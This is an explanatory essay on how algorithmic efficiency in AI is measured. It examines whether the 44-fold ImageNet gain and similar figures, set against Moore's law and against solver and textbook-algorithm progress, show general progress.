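# Measuring algorithmic progress in AI: whether efficiency gains on one metric show general progress

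## What is measured, and what "general" would mean

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is improvement in the methods used to train AI systems. Researchers usually measure it by fixing a level of performance, such as a score on a test, and working out how much less computation a newer method needs to reach it than an older one did. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) established this approach with a study of image classifiers, programs that name the object in a photograph. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. That was faster than Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, and later studies have also compared their results with it.

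A result like this concerns one score on one test, but people cite it, and the later estimates for language models, as evidence about AI algorithms as a whole. Whether this is justified depends on what the measurement holds fixed and which of several things they mean by "general".

### Compute, loss and benchmarks

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, and this takes a very large amount of arithmetic. Researchers count that arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single operations, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train a model. For image classifiers, Hernandez and Brown calculated it by multiplying the FLOPs per training image by the number of images in one pass through the data and by the number of passes.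 For language models, it is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training text. A training run of 10^27 FLOPs would take a standard laptop 30 million years, according to Transformer's article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (October 2025). Training compute for the most compute-intensive models is growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

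Performance needs a measure too. For language models the most basic one is loss, the average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a text the model has not seen. If the model gives the correct tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of 0, but real text is partly unpredictable and nobody knows how low the loss can go. Some developers report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is the same as loss. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on a test set drawn from the company's own code. These figures describe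 pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that they do not depend on the later reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve science problems or write code.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. ImageNet, the benchmark used for the 44-fold figure, is a collection of labelled photographs. Its "top-5 accuracy" is the share of photographs for which the right label is among the model's five best guesses. Benchmark scores are hard to compare. Hernandez and Brown note that a five-point gain from 94.99% to 99.99% is far more impressive than one from 89% to 94%. The first gain cuts the error rate about 500-fold, while the second cuts it by a little under half. Benchmarks also become less useful as systems master them. Systems took 15 years to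 reach human level on MNIST, a test of handwritten digits, and nine months on GLUE, a test of language understanding.

Compute is therefore attractive as a common unit. A five-point gain on one test and a small drop in loss on another are measured in different units, but one can express each as the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement.

### Reading a gain off two curves

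The conversion works because performance tends to improve smoothly with compute. A scaling law is a curve fitted to that relationship. For language models a common form is

L(C) = E + a × C^(−α)

where C is training compute, E is the floor below which loss cannot fall, and a and α are constants fitted to the data. If one subtracts E and plots the rest on logarithmic axes, the curve becomes a straight line with slope −α.

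Now take two methods, an older and a newer one, and plot performance against compute for each. Choose a performance threshold and draw a horizontal line across the graph at that height. The line meets the newer method's curve at a compute of C₁ and the older method's curve further to the right, at C₀. The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio

G = C₀ / C₁

The efficiency gain is the factor by which the older method's compute would have to grow to match the newer method's performance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes this in its newsletter as a leftward shift of the whole curve of performance against compute.

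*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how to measure the gain from a single improvement. Researchers train a model with compute C and record its performance before and after applying the improvement. They then estimate C′, the compute the unimproved model would need to match the improved one. The gain is C′/C. Both models should get the best possible result from their compute, since a badly tuned baseline inflates the ratio.

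The hard step is estimating C′, because often nobody has trained the large old-style model needed for the comparison. One can extrapolate a scaling law or, as Davidson and colleagues mostly did, settle for a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a small language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of arithmetic and factual knowledge. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

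The two curves can also be compared vertically, by how much better the newer method does at the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress both ways. But the vertical gap is measured in points or units of loss, which brings back the problem of comparing scores.

If the two scaling laws share the same floor and the same exponent α, the gain is (a₀/a₁)^(1/α), where a₀ belongs to the older method and a₁ to the newer. This gain doesn't depend on the threshold or the compute, so one number describes the improvement everywhere. If the exponents differ, the gain changes with compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore treat the gain as a function f(C), where the newer method with compute C/f(C) matches the older method with compute C. Any single published multiplier is then the value of f at one level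 of compute.

To turn a gain G over t years into a speed, researchers use either of two equivalent figures:

doubling time = t × ln 2 / ln G

annual rate = G^(1/t)

Suppose a method from 2020 needs 1.6 × 10^21 FLOPs to reach a given loss and a method from 2024 needs 10^20 to reach the same loss. Efficiency has grown 16-fold, which is four doublings in four years. The doubling time is therefore 12 months, and the growth rate is 2× per year. A rate of 3× per year would mean a doubling time of about seven and a half months.

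Both formulas assume steady exponential improvement between the two dates, so they can give absurd rates over short intervals. Epoch AI cites GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain in one month works out to 5^12, or about 244 million times, per year.

The last of the basic quantities is effective compute, which combines better methods with bigger budgets:

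effective compute = G × C

Hernandez and Brown estimated that between 2012 and 2018 the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and algorithms became 25 times as efficient. They multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. But the 25-fold figure came from image classification, and the largest runs of 2018 included systems for playing games. Multiplying the figures makes sense only if the gain in image classification is representative of gains on other tasks. Hernandez and Brown called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest, and thought 25 was more likely too low than too high.

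### Moore's law as the yardstick

In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on an integrated circuit had been doubling every year. Ten years later he revised his forecast, and in that form Moore's law is that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years with little increase in cost. The law is an empirical regularity and is not derived from physical theory.

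In popular usage, Moore's Law is a claim about performance. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, mention the version in which hardware performance doubles every two years at constant cost. Over seven years, that gives 3.5 doublings, or an increase of about 11.3 times (2^3.5). This is the source of the 11-fold figure that Hernandez and Brown compare with their 44-fold figure.

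The figure of 11 assumes an idealised rate, which Hernandez and Brown label the "original" Moore's law, and ordinary processors were improving well below that rate by then. According to Thompson and Spanuth, chip performance per dollar rose 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, slightly better than doubling every two years, but less than 10% a year after 2008. At 10% a year, performance does not quite double in seven years. That figure does not apply to the more specialised chips AI developers use for training, but "faster than Moore's law" is still a comparison with a historical norm and gives little information about the hardware of the same years.

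The two trends also concern different quantities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates hardware price performance (FLOPs per dollar) from algorithmic efficiency (performance per FLOP). The combined gain is the product of the gains in each.

Moore's law was general because it applied to general-purpose chips. In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel for a calculator chip. Intel built a processor that could run any program, rather than a circuit that could only calculate, and programmed it to work as a calculator. When chips of this kind got faster, so did almost everything people ran on them, including software by people who had never thought about chip design. Thompson and Spanuth call this "a tide that raises all boats". They argue that this shared benefit is ending as heavy uses of computing, such as deep learning, move to specialised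 processors whose improvements do little for other uses.

A better training method is not guaranteed to help with every task. A network design that suits photographs may be useless for playing Go. Hernandez and Brown conceded that Moore's law was "obviously a more general trend" than the one they had measured, but they thought that most of the techniques behind their result were not specific to images. How widely the gain applies therefore has to be tested case by case.

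### Senses of "general progress"

"AI algorithms are improving in general" can stand for at least five claims, and evidence for one of them may leave the others open.

- The gain holds at other performance levels. In Hernandez and Brown's tests, an image classifier called VGG-11 ended up more accurate than AlexNet but needed more compute to get to every level that AlexNet reached. Which of them counts as the more efficient depends on where one draws the line.
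- The gain holds on other tasks. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a language model on human examples and preferences, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, was worth more than a 3,900-fold increase in compute at following instructions. On many standard language tests it was worth nothing.
- The gain holds at other amounts of compute. For a single pair of curves this is the question about performance levels asked from the other axis, since each threshold fixes a budget. It becomes a separate question when someone applies a gain from small experiments to a far larger training run. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) contains an example: an improved rule for dividing compute between model size and data saved a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 and a factor of 4 at the scale of PaLM, a much larger model.
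- The gain holds against other baselines. Every multiplier compares a method with some reference algorithm, and Gundlach and colleagues argue that the same series of models can show exponential progress against one reference and none against another.
- The gain holds in other resources. A method that saves FLOPs may not save money or time in proportion. OpenAI, in the post that accompanied Hernandez and Brown's paper, treats dollar cost, training speed, the amount of data needed and the cost of running the finished model as separate measures.

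Researchers disagree about how many of these claims are true. Some see a broad, fast trend. Epoch AI finds that the error bars on published estimates for language models range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year, but still concludes that the compute needed for a given capability probably falls several-fold each year, because quite different approaches all allow for rapid rates. Others think rates are specific to particular problems. On this view, methods improve quickly where investment is heavy and success is easy to score, so a rate measured on such a problem is weak evidence about the rest. Hernandez and Brown's position is compatible with this view. They expected similar rates on tasks with heavy investment and widely acknowledged progress, and left open whether such rates apply more widely.

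The most recent challenge is that the measured rate depends partly on scale, baseline and data. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gains they can account for in language models to two changes whose benefit depends on the amount of compute, so developers with small compute budgets would have seen much slower progress. Epoch AI takes that finding seriously and adds that better training data may explain more of the saving in compute than better algorithms do. Its best guess is still that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of around 10 each year, so one can accept much of the challenge and still believe that the decline is fast.

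## The case for an algorithmic Moore's law

Nobody can measure the efficiency of AI algorithms as a whole, so any case for a broad trend has to rest on particular tasks. Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, made the founding version of this argument in 2020 by measuring efficiency gains on tasks that had interested researchers for years and looking into the causes. Large gains on several unrelated tasks, with causes not specific to any of them, would suggest that algorithms are improving more widely. Hernandez and Brown thought an algorithmic counterpart to Moore's law was possible but called its existence an open question.

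Part of their motive was how the field measured progress. Computer scientists judge a sorting method by how the computation it needs grows with the length of the list. Machine-learning researchers mostly announced new accuracy records, such as a gain of one percentage point on ImageNet, and ignored how much computation those records took.

### Retraining seven years of image classifiers

Hernandez and Brown compared 16 classifiers from 2012 to 2019. They trained nearly all of them from scratch on ImageNet, mostly using the example models that come with PyTorch, a neural network library. They kept the suggested training settings and did little tuning. For the newest model, EfficientNet-b0, they relied on figures from its developers.

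Hernandez and Brown set the threshold for "AlexNet-level" performance at 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the score of a PyTorch re-implementation of AlexNet. This is about four points below the 83.0% reported in the original AlexNet paper. The scores may not be fully comparable, because Hernandez and Brown tested each model on a single central crop of every photograph and some of the original papers did not.

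For each model they recorded how many epochs it took to match that score. An epoch is one full pass through the training set, which for ImageNet is 1.28 million photographs. AlexNet needs 0.77 billion operations to process one photograph. Training takes about three times as many, because the computation also has to run backwards through the network to work out how to adjust its parameters. AlexNet trained for 90 epochs, so its total was

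3 × (0.77 × 10^9) × (1.28 × 10^6) × 90 ≈ 2.66 × 10^17 FLOPs

EfficientNet-b0 needs 0.39 billion operations per photograph and got to the threshold in 4 epochs:

3 × (0.39 × 10^9) × (1.28 × 10^6) × 4 ≈ 6.0 × 10^15 FLOPs

Dividing the first total by the second gives the 44-fold gain. The table below lists AlexNet and the five later models that each set a new efficiency record at this threshold. The dates come from OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), a public list of such records.

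| Model | Date | Epochs to threshold | Billion operations per photograph | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

Training takes less compute if a model needs fewer epochs or if each epoch uses less compute, and the total gain is the product of the two savings. GoogLeNet used 2.6 times as much compute per epoch as AlexNet but needed 11 times fewer epochs. ShuffleNet used 5.5 times less compute per epoch than AlexNet and needed about 4 times fewer epochs. EfficientNet-b0 used half as much compute per epoch as AlexNet and needed 22 times fewer epochs, so most of its 44-fold gain came from needing fewer passes over the same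 photographs.

The other ten models never held the record. ResNet-50, a famous 2015 design, needed almost twice as much compute as GoogLeNet a year earlier, and a wider variant of it needed more than AlexNet. Their designers mostly wanted higher final accuracy. The 44-fold figure therefore describes the best method available at each date, and a typical new classifier improved on AlexNet by much less.

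### Checking the 16-month doubling time

A 44-fold gain is 5.46 doublings. The dates listed for AlexNet and EfficientNet-b0 are almost exactly 84 months apart, which gives a doubling time of 15.4 months. A straight line fitted to all six records on a logarithmic scale gives about 16 months, the published figure. Hernandez and Brown give the period as seven years in their text but six in a summary table. Seven fits the published figure, since six would mean a doubling time of 13 months.

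The arithmetic holds up, but the 44-fold figure depends on some fairly arbitrary choices, such as when to stop training AlexNet. It had reached 78.8% accuracy by epoch 62, and the remaining 28 epochs added only 0.3 points. If its creators had stopped at epoch 62, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain. Hernandez and Brown pointed this out and saw no simple way to correct for it. The choice has little effect on the doubling time, since a 30-fold gain over seven years gives about 17 months.

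A more serious problem is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the network's parameters. The usual schedule held it steady for 30 epochs and then cut it tenfold, which made accuracy jump, so many models crossed the threshold at exactly epoch 31, whatever their design. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cuts with a smooth decline for every model except AlexNet. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four without meaningfully changing final accuracy. A factor of four is as large as the ratio between the 44-fold gain they measured and the 11-fold gain that Moore's law would have produced.

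This adjustment is fairly defensible, since AlexNet was the only model whose designers had optimised it for this level of accuracy. But it means that a small change in training procedure that nobody would call a new algorithm can change the result as much as several years of progress.

Other omissions could make the 44-fold figure too low or too high. The AlexNet re-implementation probably started from better initial parameter values than the original, which would make the measured gain too small. Leaving out the savings from less precise arithmetic would have the same effect. But EfficientNet came out of an automated search through many possible designs, and the figure excludes the computation used in that search. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) later estimated statistically that the doubling time for ImageNet was about nine months, with a 95% interval from under 4 months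 to over 25. It seems safe to conclude that efficiency on this task improved at least roughly as fast as Moore's law, though the exact doubling time is much less certain.

### Other thresholds and other tasks

Hernandez and Brown worried that the rate might depend heavily on the accuracy level they had picked, so they repeated the comparison at ResNet-50's level, 92.9% top-5 accuracy. EfficientNet-b1, a slightly larger relative of EfficientNet-b0, reached that level in 71 epochs. They report a 10-fold gain over four years and a doubling time of 17 months, and were surprised at how close this was to the 16 months they had found at the first level.

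The agreement is looser than it looks. A 10-fold gain in four years means a doubling about every 14 months, but the amounts of compute on OpenAI's list imply a 23-fold gain, which would mean a doubling about every 11 months. All of these rates are still fast, so the result suggests that 79.1% was not an unusual threshold. It is weak evidence about other tasks, since it uses the same photographs and both comparisons end with an EfficientNet.

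Translation is a better test of breadth. In 2014 a system called Seq2Seq set a mark for translating English into French on a standard test. Three years later came the Transformer, the network design on which most language models have since relied. It matched Seq2Seq's score about 20% of the way through its training run, which used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOPs in total. Seq2Seq had used 4.0 × 10^19, so the gain was

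(4.0 × 10^19) / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18) ≈ 61

That is a doubling every six months. Against GNMT, a Google translation system from 2016, the Transformer's gain was 9-fold in one year.

The 61-fold figure also has a baseline problem, because its Seq2Seq entry is an ensemble, a group of separately trained models that produce a translation together. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 survey of training compute, puts a single Seq2Seq model at about 7.3 × 10^18 FLOPs, less than a fifth of the ensemble's total. The same calculation against that single model gives only an 11-fold gain. This estimate is too low, because one model translates worse than the ensemble and the Transformer would have matched it earlier in training. But some of the 61-fold gain comes from replacing a very compute-intensive way of adding accuracy.

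The remaining evidence comes from games. One year after AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero reached the same strength at Go with about 8 times less compute. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, had trained for ten months before it beat the world champions. When OpenAI retrained it from scratch, it reached the same skill with 5 times less compute. Hernandez and Brown date the retrained version to two months after the championship match, which gives a doubling time for efficiency of 25 days.

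Hernandez and Brown warned against reading much into the Go and Dota results. In both cases one research group was improving its own recent system over a short period, whereas the vision and translation results reflect the work of a large community over years. Dota's publisher also changed the game's rules about every two weeks during the original training, and an unknown share of the original training compute went toward adapting to the changes. Hernandez and Brown put more weight on a calculation that if efficiency improved only another 3-fold for Go and 5-fold for Dota over the following five years, both would still have outpaced image classification.

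Every task on their list showed a large gain, which supports the idea that efficiency improves widely, but not the idea that it improves at a common rate. The doubling times range from 25 days to 17 months, a ratio of about 20 to 1, and even without the two games they range from 4 to 17 months.

### Techniques that might carry over

Hernandez and Brown had a second argument for breadth, which rests on the causes of the 44-fold gain. They credited five:

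- Batch normalisation keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range during training. Its inventors had reported a 14-fold saving in the compute needed to match an earlier image classifier called Inception.
- Residual connections let a signal skip past a layer and rejoin the network further on, which makes deep networks easier to train.
- Sparsity means leaving out many of the connections between layers. GoogLeNet's designers named it as their main inspiration, and GoogLeNet was 4.3 times as efficient as AlexNet.
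- Appropriate scaling means matching the size of the network to the accuracy one wants. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50 to suit the AlexNet threshold, it became 2.1 times as efficient.
- Architecture search is the automated hunt for better designs that produced EfficientNet, which was 1.8 times as efficient as the best ShuffleNet.

None of these ideas is specific to photographs. The Transformer also uses residual connections and a form of normalisation, so at least some of them carried over from vision to language.

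The contribution of each technique is much less certain. Measuring it properly would require ablations, which are experiments that remove one component at a time, but Hernandez and Brown ran only a few. When they removed batch normalisation from a ShuffleNet, the network did not learn at all, so they could not measure how much it contributed. For the other techniques, they relied on claims by each model's designers, who they noted have an incentive to emphasise what is new. The gains from individual techniques also may not simply multiply when researchers combine them.

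Also, the fact that a technique works on many tasks does not show that it improves efficiency at the same rate on each. Residual connections may help on nearly every task, yet improve efficiency tenfold on one and hardly at all on another. Hernandez and Brown accepted this and thought it possible that the same techniques would bring only small gains on, for example, certain reasoning tasks.

### Gains that come with a new capability

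The measurement begins only once some system has reached the threshold. AlexNet was the first to do so, and the 44-fold figure excludes any efficiency it gained over the methods of 2011. Hernandez and Brown believed that this unmeasured progress is the larger part, and that the figure may greatly understate progress in image classification.

OpenAI's researchers use Go as their main example. They guessed that scaling up DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari video games, to match AlphaGo at Go could easily have taken 1,000 times AlphaGo's compute, or more. They also suggested that a new capability in general might represent a 100-fold gain or more over older methods. If one goes far enough back, the only available method is brute-force search, and the saving becomes astronomical. They compared the pattern to the "tick-tock" cycle of chip makers, since a new capability first appears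 using a great deal of compute and refinements then reduce the amount needed.

The argument is plausible, but its numbers are guesses because nobody trained the giant DQN. Hernandez and Brown conceded that such comparisons can produce huge figures without much meaning, and suggested using scaling laws to get better estimates.

The point also gives only limited support to an algorithmic Moore's law. It raises the estimate of total progress, but it attributes most of that progress to occasional breakthroughs, which are hard to predict from a smooth trend in refinements. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, used a similar point against a forecast built on steady efficiency gains. *Bio Anchors*, a summary of that dispute, quotes his argument that if methods had become about 50 times more efficient since before deep learning, then the old methods with 50 times the computing power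 should have matched any feat of 2021, which he regarded as absurd. According to the summary, the forecast allowed for normal progress in algorithms but left out paradigm shifts.

### The choice of tasks

Hernandez and Brown looked for tasks that had attracted a great deal of money or research time, on which people agreed that AI had made large progress, and for which there was enough public information to do the calculation. These requirements are sensible for a first study, but they exclude tasks on which progress had been slow, so the selection partly explains why the study found progress. Hernandez and Brown acknowledged that problems with high investment may be biased towards those on which researchers are making progress.

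Hernandez and Brown took some encouragement from older studies by Katja Grace and Robert Bixby, which had found software gains comparable to Moore's law in areas such as chess and mathematical optimisation. But they did not know whether general or task-specific techniques would drive future gains, or how gains would add up as the field moved from one benchmark to the next. They declined to predict whether the trend would last, though they said that gains of only 2-fold every five years would be a clear sign that algorithmic progress had slowed.

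Systematic measurement could have settled some of this. In April 2020, OpenAI set up a public list of efficiency records to provide such measurement, beginning with ImageNet and translation, and invited outsiders to submit new records. A copy from January 2025 contains only the entries from the launch and was last changed on 1 June 2020.

### From 25-fold to 7.5-million-fold

Hernandez and Brown's boldest use of their result was to estimate that effective compute had risen 7.5-million-fold. They multiplied a 300,000-fold increase in actual compute by a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. The first figure comes from OpenAI's 2018 survey, which counted the operations behind well-known systems and was meant to be accurate within a factor of two or three. The second is ShuffleNet v2's gain over AlexNet, since EfficientNet did not appear until 2019.

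Hernandez and Brown split the factor of 300,000 further, into a factor of 8 from cheaper hardware (six years of Moore's law) and a factor of 37,500 from bigger budgets and more chips working in parallel. On these figures, algorithms contributed about three times as much as cheaper hardware, and both contributed far less than bigger budgets and more chips.

The product, effective compute, is the amount of compute it would have taken to match the systems of 2018 by scaling up the models of 2012, with more parameters, more data and some tuning, but no new ideas. Multiplying by 25 assumes that every FLOP in a very large 2018 training run achieved as much as 25 FLOPs would have with 2012 methods.

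The estimate requires the gain to be the same across tasks and scales. To address differences between tasks, Hernandez and Brown limited it to training runs near the peak size of 2018, such as those for games and language, where they had measured faster progress than in image classification. One can read the claim as being about 2012 methods in general, since it is odd to speak of an enlarged AlexNet playing Go.

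*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* measures a 25-fold efficiency gain on classifiers whose training took less than 3 × 10^17 FLOPs, then applies it to runs 300,000 times as large as AlexNet's. The same multiplier holds at both scales only if the scaling curves of the old and new methods are parallel, an assumption that Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes as an oversimplification. In the image results, only the ResNet-50 threshold tests this assumption, and ResNet-50's training run was only about 5.5 times as large as AlexNet's. The factor of 25 is too small for the largest runs if the advantage of newer methods grows with compute, and too large if it shrinks.

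### What forecasters did with the figure

Forecasters applied the 16-month doubling time to AI in general because it was almost the only number of its kind in 2020. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, an online essay, calculated that machine learning would become about 160 times more efficient by 2030 if all of it improved at the rate of image classification, and gave a final range of 100 to 1,000 times. A note added to the essay later expresses less confidence.

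Ajeya Cotra, who published an influential forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, started from the 16-month figure but assumed slower progress. She reasoned that large groups of researchers can directly optimise a narrow benchmark but not a transformative system that does not yet exist, and that such a system might need progress on several partly separate problems.

Cotra's cautious adjustment moved her estimate in the wrong direction. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that she assumed algorithmic gains of about 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%, and that this was the largest reason her forecast came out decades too late. Even the unadjusted 16 months, equivalent to 68% a year, would have been too slow. Alexander suggests that matching AlexNet had become an easy task, with the simple improvements already made, while the hardest current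 tasks still left a lot of room for improvement.

A commenter on *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* had argued nearly the opposite. Once someone has solved a task, the commenter wrote, it is easy to find a much faster way to reach the same solution, so speed-ups on solved tasks exaggerate progress on unsolved ones. Later estimates for language models fit Alexander's account better. But if either account is right, the rate depends on the task's difficulty and how much work people have already put into it, so the 16-month figure does not describe AI algorithms in general.

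## Why rates differ from problem to problem

If the rate of progress in AI depends on a task's difficulty and on how much work has already gone into it, the same should hold for algorithms outside AI. Computer scientists have spent decades speeding up programs for sorting, chess and scheduling, and their records cover many more problems than the AI studies do. Most of this evidence suggests that the rate of progress on one problem over one period is a poor guide to progress in the rest of the field.

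### Six domains before deep learning

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) gathered readily available data on logical satisfiability, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. She concluded that gains from better algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from better hardware.

Often nobody had run the old and new programs on the same computer, so Grace subtracted an estimate of the hardware's share from the total improvement. For example, the best chess programs had gained about 50 points a year for four decades on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. To divide up those points, she needed to know how much faster processors help. Users of chess forums estimated that doubling processor speed adds 60 points, while a hardware change on one rating list implied a gain of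 between 0 and 30. If speed doubles every two years, faster processors account for between 0 and 30 of the 50 points gained each year. Grace's estimate that hardware contributed about half falls within this range, but the range is too wide to confirm it. For factoring, she could not separate the contributions of hardware and software.

Her data on satisfiability (SAT) are cleaner. A SAT problem asks whether any combination of true and false values meets a list of logical conditions, and researchers hold regular competitions between programs that solve them. Grace compared the best times on 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011, on similar hardware. Times fell by 35% over two years on average, or about 19% a year. But results for individual problems were spread almost evenly between no improvement and a near-total reduction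 in time, and a few problems took two to ten times longer than before. Times improved by 24% a year on problems that had initially taken over 100 seconds, and by 9% a year on those that had taken under a second.

### Half a million-fold in 21 years

Grace found the fastest progress in mixed-integer programming. A linear program is a problem of finding the best values of some quantities, such as how much of each product a factory should make, within limits that are all linear equations or inequalities. In a mixed-integer program, some of the quantities must also be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft an airline should buy, which usually makes the problem much harder.

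Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, used identical machines to test twelve releases of CPLEX, a commercial solver, on 1,892 real-world problems. For each pair of consecutive releases, he calculated the ratio of solving times on every problem that at least one of them could solve, and took the geometric mean. Multiplying these means gave a speed-up of over 29,000-fold between 1991 and 2007. Later releases of Gurobi, a newer solver that started out about as fast as CPLEX, added a factor of 16.2 by 2012. Hernandez and Brown put the total at about 500,000-fold over 21 years, a doubling every 13 months, whereas Moore's law would have given about 1,500-fold.

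Bixby stopped each run after 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours, and recorded that time for any problem the solver had not solved. The cap makes the older solvers look faster than they were, so Hernandez and Brown considered the total conservative. But they pointed out that Bixby was the chief executive of Gurobi and had an incentive to show large gains. The set of problems behind each ratio also changed from one pair of releases to the next, so the total is a projection, and nobody measured it on a fixed set of problems.

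*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) found much slower progress over a later period. Algorithms for mixed-integer programs became about 50 times faster in two decades, doubling in speed every three and a half years, while hardware became about 20 times faster. Koch and colleagues warn that their averages have a very high variance. They add that the averages considerably understate the gain because the old solvers could not solve many problems that now take seconds.

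The 13-month trend also averages over some large jumps. A 1998 release of CPLEX was over ten times faster than the one before it. Researchers had published thirty years of relevant theory, but commercial solvers had used almost none of it, and the developers of CPLEX set out to include as much as they could. The trend therefore partly reflects when companies adopted old ideas.

Rapid algorithmic progress can stop even after many years, as it did in ordinary linear programming. Bixby found that linear programming algorithms became about 3,300 times faster between 1988 and 2004. That is a doubling every 16 months, the same rate that Hernandez and Brown later found for image classifiers. At that rate, the algorithms would have become nearly 60 times faster again by 2012, but according to Bixby there was essentially no further gain. Mixed-integer solvers kept getting faster over those years,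 even though they solve linear programs as one of their steps.

Even the 3,300-fold figure is an average over very different cases. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) describes a production-planning problem that took 29.8 days with the 1988 software and 59 seconds with the 2003 software on the same computer. That is a 43,500-fold gain, 13 times the average. Both versions used the simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, so the gain came entirely from better ways of carrying it out.

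### How problems come to be measured

Grace advised treating many of her estimates as optimistic. People are more likely to notice and report on a problem when progress on it is unusually fast, and mixed-integer programming attracted attention partly for this reason. Authors may also have a motive to choose good examples. For instance, Grace's physics figures came from a report that apparently aimed to win support for large simulations.

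Benchmarks add a further bias because researchers direct effort towards whatever is measured. It is easier to test how accurately a program transcribes speech in one setting than how many settings it can handle, though users may care more about the range of settings. Grace therefore expected progress on well-defined measures to overstate the progress people want. She trusted competitions more than comparisons assembled afterwards.

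SAT gives a rough idea of how much the choice of problems can matter. The computer scientist João Marques-Silva chose a set of problems to illustrate how quickly solvers had improved. One of them took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, a gain of about 180,000-fold, though Grace could not tell how much of it came from hardware. Performance on the competition problems improved by 19% a year. The periods differ, so this is not a clean comparison. Even Marques-Silva's selection included a problem that no solver finished within the time limit in any year he listed.

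### A sample drawn from textbooks

In 2010, a council of scientific advisers to the US president wrote that gains from algorithms had vastly exceeded those from faster processors in many areas. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) objected that the council's evidence came only from linear solvers, and they set out to collect a broader sample.

For "How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?", Sherry and Thompson looked at what 20 leading universities taught in computer science and chose 11 subfields that many of them covered. For each subfield they took one textbook per decade since the 1960s, where one existed, for a total of 57. From these they identified 113 "algorithm families", each consisting of the known methods for one problem, and traced each family's history through more than 1,137 research papers. This procedure selects problems that textbook authors considered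 important, whether or not anyone had made progress on them.

Sherry and Thompson then compared the first method in each family with the best later one. They counted the steps that each method needs in the worst case as a function of n, the size of the input, and ignored constant multipliers. For hardware, they used a standard benchmark of processor speed. The results for 110 families depend heavily on n:

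| Size of problem (n) | Share of families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement even on large problems. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. These fast-improving families typically started with an exponential-time method, in which each item added to the input multiplies the number of steps, and later got a method whose steps grow only as a power of the size of the input.

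A simple example shows why size matters so much. Suppose that the best method for a problem takes n² steps and someone discovers one that takes n log₂ n. The gain is

n² / (n log₂ n) = n / log₂ n

The efficiency gain is 1,000/9.97, or about 100-fold, for n = 1,000, and 1,000,000/19.9, or about 50,000-fold, for n = 1,000,000. If this was the only discovery in 20 years, efficiency doubled every three years on the small problem and every 15 months on the large one. Progress was therefore slower than Moore's law on the small problem and faster on the large one, so no single factor describes the gain from this discovery.

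Constant multipliers can complicate this. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* points out that a method whose steps grow in proportion to n can lose to an n² method on small inputs if each of its steps takes much more computation, and that some neural-network methods help only at large scale. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the constants for 65% of their algorithm families, and including them made almost no difference.

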